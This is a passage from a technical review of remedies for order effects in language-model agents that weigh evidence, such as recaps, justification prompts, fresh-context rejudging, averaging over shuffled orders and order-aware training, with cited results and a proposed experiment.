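*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested whether restating earlier information helps models when instructions arrive over many turns. It split complete instructions into pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when models received the whole instruction at once. The study then tried two remedies on four of the tasks. One repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn, and the other repeated them once in a final recap. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

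| Model | Whole instruction at once | In pieces | Repetition at every turn | Final recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The final recap recovered about half the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) ran similar tests on systems that retrieve documents before answering, and found that a recap could recover most or all of the loss. But the recap worked less well as a search query than the user's last message. An agent should therefore recap the evidence just before its verdict and keep the recap out of its search queries.

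Neither study measured order effects, so how recaps change them is unknown. The pieces of an instruction also complement each other, while favourable and critical reports conflict, so the findings may not carry over. A recap also has its own order, and if the software repeats everything at every turn, the first of eight reports appears eight times and the last only once, which could create primacy. Giving a single recap, shuffled or sorted by topic, would avoid this.

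*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes two kinds of recap. In one, the model is given a fixed instruction to list all applicable conditions before answering. In the other, the software supplies the list and replaces any condition the user has since revised. The second is safer for recapping evidence, because the model can't leave out a report that contradicts its conclusion, but the software needs a way to identify which reports are out of date.

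No published experiment seems to test whether simply telling a model to re-read its documents reduces order effects.

### Demanding a justification

Accountability is supposed to help people by making careful work worth the effort. A model has no reputation to protect, but it can vary how much it writes before it answers. Bessis and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt: telling the models to act as a legal expert, to take their time and reason carefully, or to be prepared to justify the judgment with details from the case.

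Instructing the models to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's recency effect by 0.32 points, from an average of about 1.5. Demanding justification did not detectably change GPT-4o's recency effect and roughly doubled GPT-5.2's, from about 0.4 to 0.8 points. None of the prompts removed the recency effect in either model.

This is a partial test of accountability. The models had to reply with only a number, so they never wrote a justification, and GPT-4o had no room to write out careful reasoning. Written reasoning can change how models weight evidence, but it can overcorrect. In the test by Igoe and colleagues, it reduced primacy in Qwen3 but gave Ibis0 a slight recency effect.

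*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* suggests that a model that answers before giving its justification may only rationalise its answer, so the justification should at least come first. In the triage study by Srirag and colleagues, neither prompting the model to plan first nor taking a majority vote over five answers helped most models.

A consider-the-opposite prompt asks the model for reasons why its current conclusion might be wrong. No one seems to have tested whether this reduces order effects in language models. The closest work is on anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) put an "expert" opinion in the prompt and found that step-by-step reasoning, reflection and an instruction to ignore the opinion did not effectively reduce the opinion's influence on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It suggests giving the model information from several angles instead. *Understanding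 the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also found no complete remedy, though reasoning helped most.

A consider-the-opposite prompt could lead a model to abandon a correct conclusion. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested gave too much weight to advice that opposed their answers, and they might do the same with their own objections.

### Keeping a running list

A written record makes people attend to every item and lets them compare items side by side. It could help an agent for a different reason, since compaction may remove early documents from the context. A simple version would have one line per document, with its date, source and what it shows. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) proposes a similar format for programming. Before each new request, the software inserts a one-line summary of every earlier turn and a reminder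 that all earlier requirements still apply.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a more selective record, using software that archives all the earlier text and picks out the relevant blocks for each request. The selected context averaged under 100 tokens, compared with over 1,000 for the full history. On conversations that revealed an instruction in pieces, this raised the two models' accuracy by 19.8 and 41.2 points over the full history, and by 10.0 and 30.8 points over a summary. One possible reason is that much of the full history consisted of the model's own failed attempts.

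The effect on order is again unknown. Selection could even make matters worse if the software favoured documents that resembled the agent's current hypothesis.

A list of evidence could remove order effects by design if a separate model call judged each document alone and software added up the log-odds. DeepRewind, software by Abaskohi and colleagues, keeps a similar sum for each claim. The list would also have to record where each report came from to avoid counting copies twice.

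### Starting again in a fresh context

A human reviewer usually sees the subordinate's conclusion and may anchor on it. With an agent, the software can give a new model call the documents without the first call's conclusion. But the new call has the same position bias, so it should read the documents in a different order. Otherwise it may repeat the first call's mistake and seem to confirm it.

*ERGO* (2025) comes closest to testing whether restating information reduces order effects. It uses the model's uncertainty to decide when to restart the conversation from a single prompt that combines everything the user has said. GPT-4o-mini scored 44.3 when it received instructions in pieces, 57.7 with a final recap and 71.8 with restarts, compared with 73.8 when it received the whole instruction at once. The recap and the restart both restate the user's information, but only the restart removes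 the model's earlier answers. Its higher score fits the finding in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models rely too much on their previous wrong answers. Like the other studies of restating, *ERGO* measured task performance, so it is unknown whether either method reduces order effects.

Software can also delete just the agent's first answer, which made Gemma much more likely to change its answer in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. VentureBeat's article on that study, *Google study shows LLMs abandon correct answers under pressure*, suggests periodically summarising a long conversation in neutral terms, leaving out who made each choice, and starting again from the summary. The summary method is untested, and a summary written by the same model may still favour the model's earlier conclusion.

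Researchers can also weaken the influence of earlier answers inside the network while leaving their text in place. In *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), this made later answers depend less on earlier ones, but in some models it also changed the answers to questions asked on their own. The study advises against using the method in practice without testing it on the specific task. Deleting the earlier answers is simpler and leaves the model unchanged.

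### Judging several orders and averaging

A juror can't hear the same trial twice with no memory of the first hearing, but separate model calls can read the same documents in different orders. Suppose an agent's final belief that a supplier is sound is 0.62 when the favourable reports come first and 0.74 when they come last. The average in log-odds is:

(0.49 + 1.05) / 2 = 0.77

Averaging the log-odds gives a probability of about 0.68, as does averaging the probabilities directly, but the two methods give different results when one answer is extreme. For beliefs of 0.50 and 0.98, the log-odds average is 0.88 and the direct average is 0.74. Log-odds suit independent evidence because the log-odds contributions of each piece can be added, but they also let one overconfident answer dominate the average.

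Averaging over the two orders gives every report the same weight, but that weight may still be wrong. In the earlier example, a report had a weight of 0.86 in the first half and 1.06 in the second, and averaging gave every report a weight of 0.96. If the model had given every report half its proper weight in both positions, averaging would not have corrected the error.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, prove a related result for averaged probabilities. They measure error by log loss, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability:

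average loss of a single order = loss of the averaged prediction + a term that is never negative

Averaging over evidence orders is at least as good as picking one order at random. On 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence each, it reduced the loss by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Averaging a model's predictions over different orders may not produce many more correct answers. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B exam questions with the worked examples in 16 different orders, and averaging the predictions did not detectably improve accuracy. The averaged prediction was wrong on 359 questions, and the model got 319 of those wrong in every order.

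Disagreement between orders can also be a sign that the evidence is too weak for a decision. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) averages a yes-or-no probability over several orders and also tracks a conservative lower value. The system answers only if it estimates that the evidence contains enough information for the required reliability. Otherwise it declines to answer or looks for more evidence.

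#### The cost

*Bias by Necessity* argues that removing order effects exactly by averaging requires every possible order, which is impractical for more than a few reports. A random sample is much cheaper, because the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders:

orders needed = (standard deviation across orders / acceptable error)²

If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.06 across orders, averaging over 36 orders reduces the error to about 0.01. With the largest possible standard deviation, 0.50, the same error requires 2,500 orders. The model has to reread the whole file for each order.

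If a report's weight depends only on its position, ten rotations are enough to give ten reports equal weight. Each report appears in every position once, so averaging the log-odds across the rotations evens out the weights. This doesn't work if a report's effect also depends on what came just before it.

Asking for several estimates takes even less compute, but it leaves the evidence in the same order. The title of *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) indicates that this technique does not reliably remove bias.

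#### When averaging gives the wrong answer

Averaging over shuffled orders discards any information in the original order. Suppose a user provides a supplier's undated reports in the order they were written, and the last one replaces the first. Shuffling them hides which one is current. The software can avoid this by labelling each report with its original position before shuffling.

Chlon and colleagues showed that a different intervention, removing the model's information about each example's position in the prompt, can also do harm when order matters. When order was irrelevant, the intervention reduced the variation between orders by a factor of about 21 and barely changed the loss, but when the first example had a special meaning, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66.

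Averaging also can't correct a collection effect, because every ordering of the file still lacks the documents the agent never opened. The user would have to run separate investigations from different starting documents, combine their files, and have new model calls judge the combined file in several orders. Even then, the combined file could lack evidence that none of the investigations looked for.

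### Training models to ignore order

Training could make a model less sensitive to order without the need to repeat each judgment. One way is to train it on shuffled copies of each example, but this can teach it to give the same wrong answer every time. *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary training on Llama-3.2-3B. On questions with retrieved documents, shuffling raised agreement across eight orders from 81.2% to 86.5% but lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 56.3%. On maths problems, accuracy fell from 22.8% to 14.4%.

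Chu and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their method compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question, and the question's average score with that of other questions:

reward signal = α × (average for this question − average for all questions) + (1 − α) × (this answer − average for this question)

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, and α sets the balance between the two comparisons. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model answers one question correctly in all four orders and another in only two. The average score across both questions is 0.75. Correct answers to either question get a signal of +0.125, and wrong answers to the second get −0.375. If the method compared only answers to the same question, the consistently correct answers would get a signal of zero. Consistently wrong answers score badly, so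 the model can't succeed by repeating itself. Chu and colleagues report improvements in both accuracy and stability on documents, maths and sentiment classification.

Developers can also train a model with a direct penalty for changing its answer when the order changes. *Zuse* (2026), a decision model for European languages, changed its answer in 13.6% of order tests before training on reordered copies and in 13.1% afterwards. Across training runs of its 27-billion-parameter version, the rate averaged 4.5% with a direct penalty and 6.4% without one. A stronger penalty on a smaller version cut the rate from 10.5% to 6.8% but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

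Some training against order effects targets bias in how models choose between options, rather than in how they weigh evidence that arrives over time. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reorders the answer options, or the two responses a model has to compare. A model trained this way could learn to ignore the order of its options and still give too much weight to the last document it reads.

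#### Teaching a model what counts as new evidence

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on synthetic reports. Each report said whether it contained a new measurement or repeated an earlier one, and the prompt gave each source's past accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the correct belief with Bayes' rule. Besides teaching the models some of these beliefs directly, the training penalised them if:

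- their belief changed after a report that only repeated earlier evidence
- a new measurement changed their belief by the wrong amount
- reversing two new reports changed their final belief

After eight repetitions of the same measurement, the log-odds of models trained on correct beliefs alone had drifted by 1.01 and 1.11 on average, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for models given the full training.

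In a test of three versions of Qwen3-4B, reversing the order of two reports changed the model's log-odds by an average of 0.118 when the extra training covered only evidence that should not change a belief. The average difference fell to 0.043 when the training also covered the correct response to new measurements, and to 0.036 with the order penalty. Near a probability of 0.50, these differences are about 3, 1.1 and 0.9 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore came from examples of combining new measurements, which taught the model how far to update, and little came from the order penalty. This comparison used one training run per version.

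After a single new measurement, the trained models' errors were about the same size as the comparison models', so their stability did not come from ignoring evidence. They also became much better at telling new evidence from copies. One test compared the effect of a new report with that of a repeated report with the same author and result. The difference in the comparison Qwen model's belief was 3% of the correct size, compared with 78% for the Qwen model with the full training.

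However, these were small models answering artificial yes-or-no questions, and the prompt always gave the correct origin of each report. The gains were much smaller when the sources' track records and the starting probabilities differed from those in training.

### How to tell whether a remedy worked

A successful remedy shrinks the order gap while the agent still responds properly to strong evidence. Both conditions are needed because an agent that answers 0.50 to every question has no order effect but ignores the evidence. An experimenter can check the response by adding a report with a known, high likelihood ratio. A ratio of 20, for example, should raise the log-odds by 3.0. The table shows invented results for three remedies.

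| Version | Order gap | Change after the decisive report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −0.56 | +2.4 | |
| Remedy A | −0.10 | +2.3 | Success |
| Remedy B | −0.10 | +0.7 | The agent now ignores evidence |
| Remedy C | +0.50 | +2.4 | Primacy has replaced recency |

The experimenter should set the thresholds in advance. A reasonable standard would be for the gap to shrink by at least half and the response to the decisive report to move no more than 10% further from the correct value. The gap in each case matters as well as the average, after a correction for the noise floor like the one Paruchuri and colleagues use for changed answers.

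Averaging an agent's judgments from one order of evidence and its reverse always gives the same result whichever order comes first, so the measured gap is zero even if the judgment is poor. Experimenters should instead compare averages from different pairs of orders.

#### An experiment on several remedies

An experimenter could simulate 60 suppliers and write eight independent, dated reports about each, with known likelihood ratios. Each set would have two versions, one with an extra, decisive report and one without. The extra report would appear equally often early, in the middle and late in the sequence. The experimenter would give the agent one report per turn and tell it that the order was random.

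The baseline agent would state its belief after every report and keep those answers in its context. Six other versions would each use one remedy:

- no interim answers
- a shuffled restatement of the evidence before the verdict
- a written justification before the verdict
- a running evidence list
- a fresh-context judgment of the shuffled file
- an average over two orders

An eighth version would add text unrelated to the supplier, equal in length to the restatement, to test whether any benefit came just from having more text before the answer. With two orders and five runs per order, the experiment would need 60 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 8 = 9,600 final judgments, plus extra calls for averaging. It should include several current models, because models can differ in both the direction of the order effect and their response to a remedy.

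A smaller set of cases should make the order of the reports informative. The reports would have no dates, the user would say that they arrived in the order the supplier wrote them, and the last report would withdraw the first. A good remedy should preserve the correct order effect in these cases. If shuffling or averaging removed it, the remedy would also have discarded useful information.
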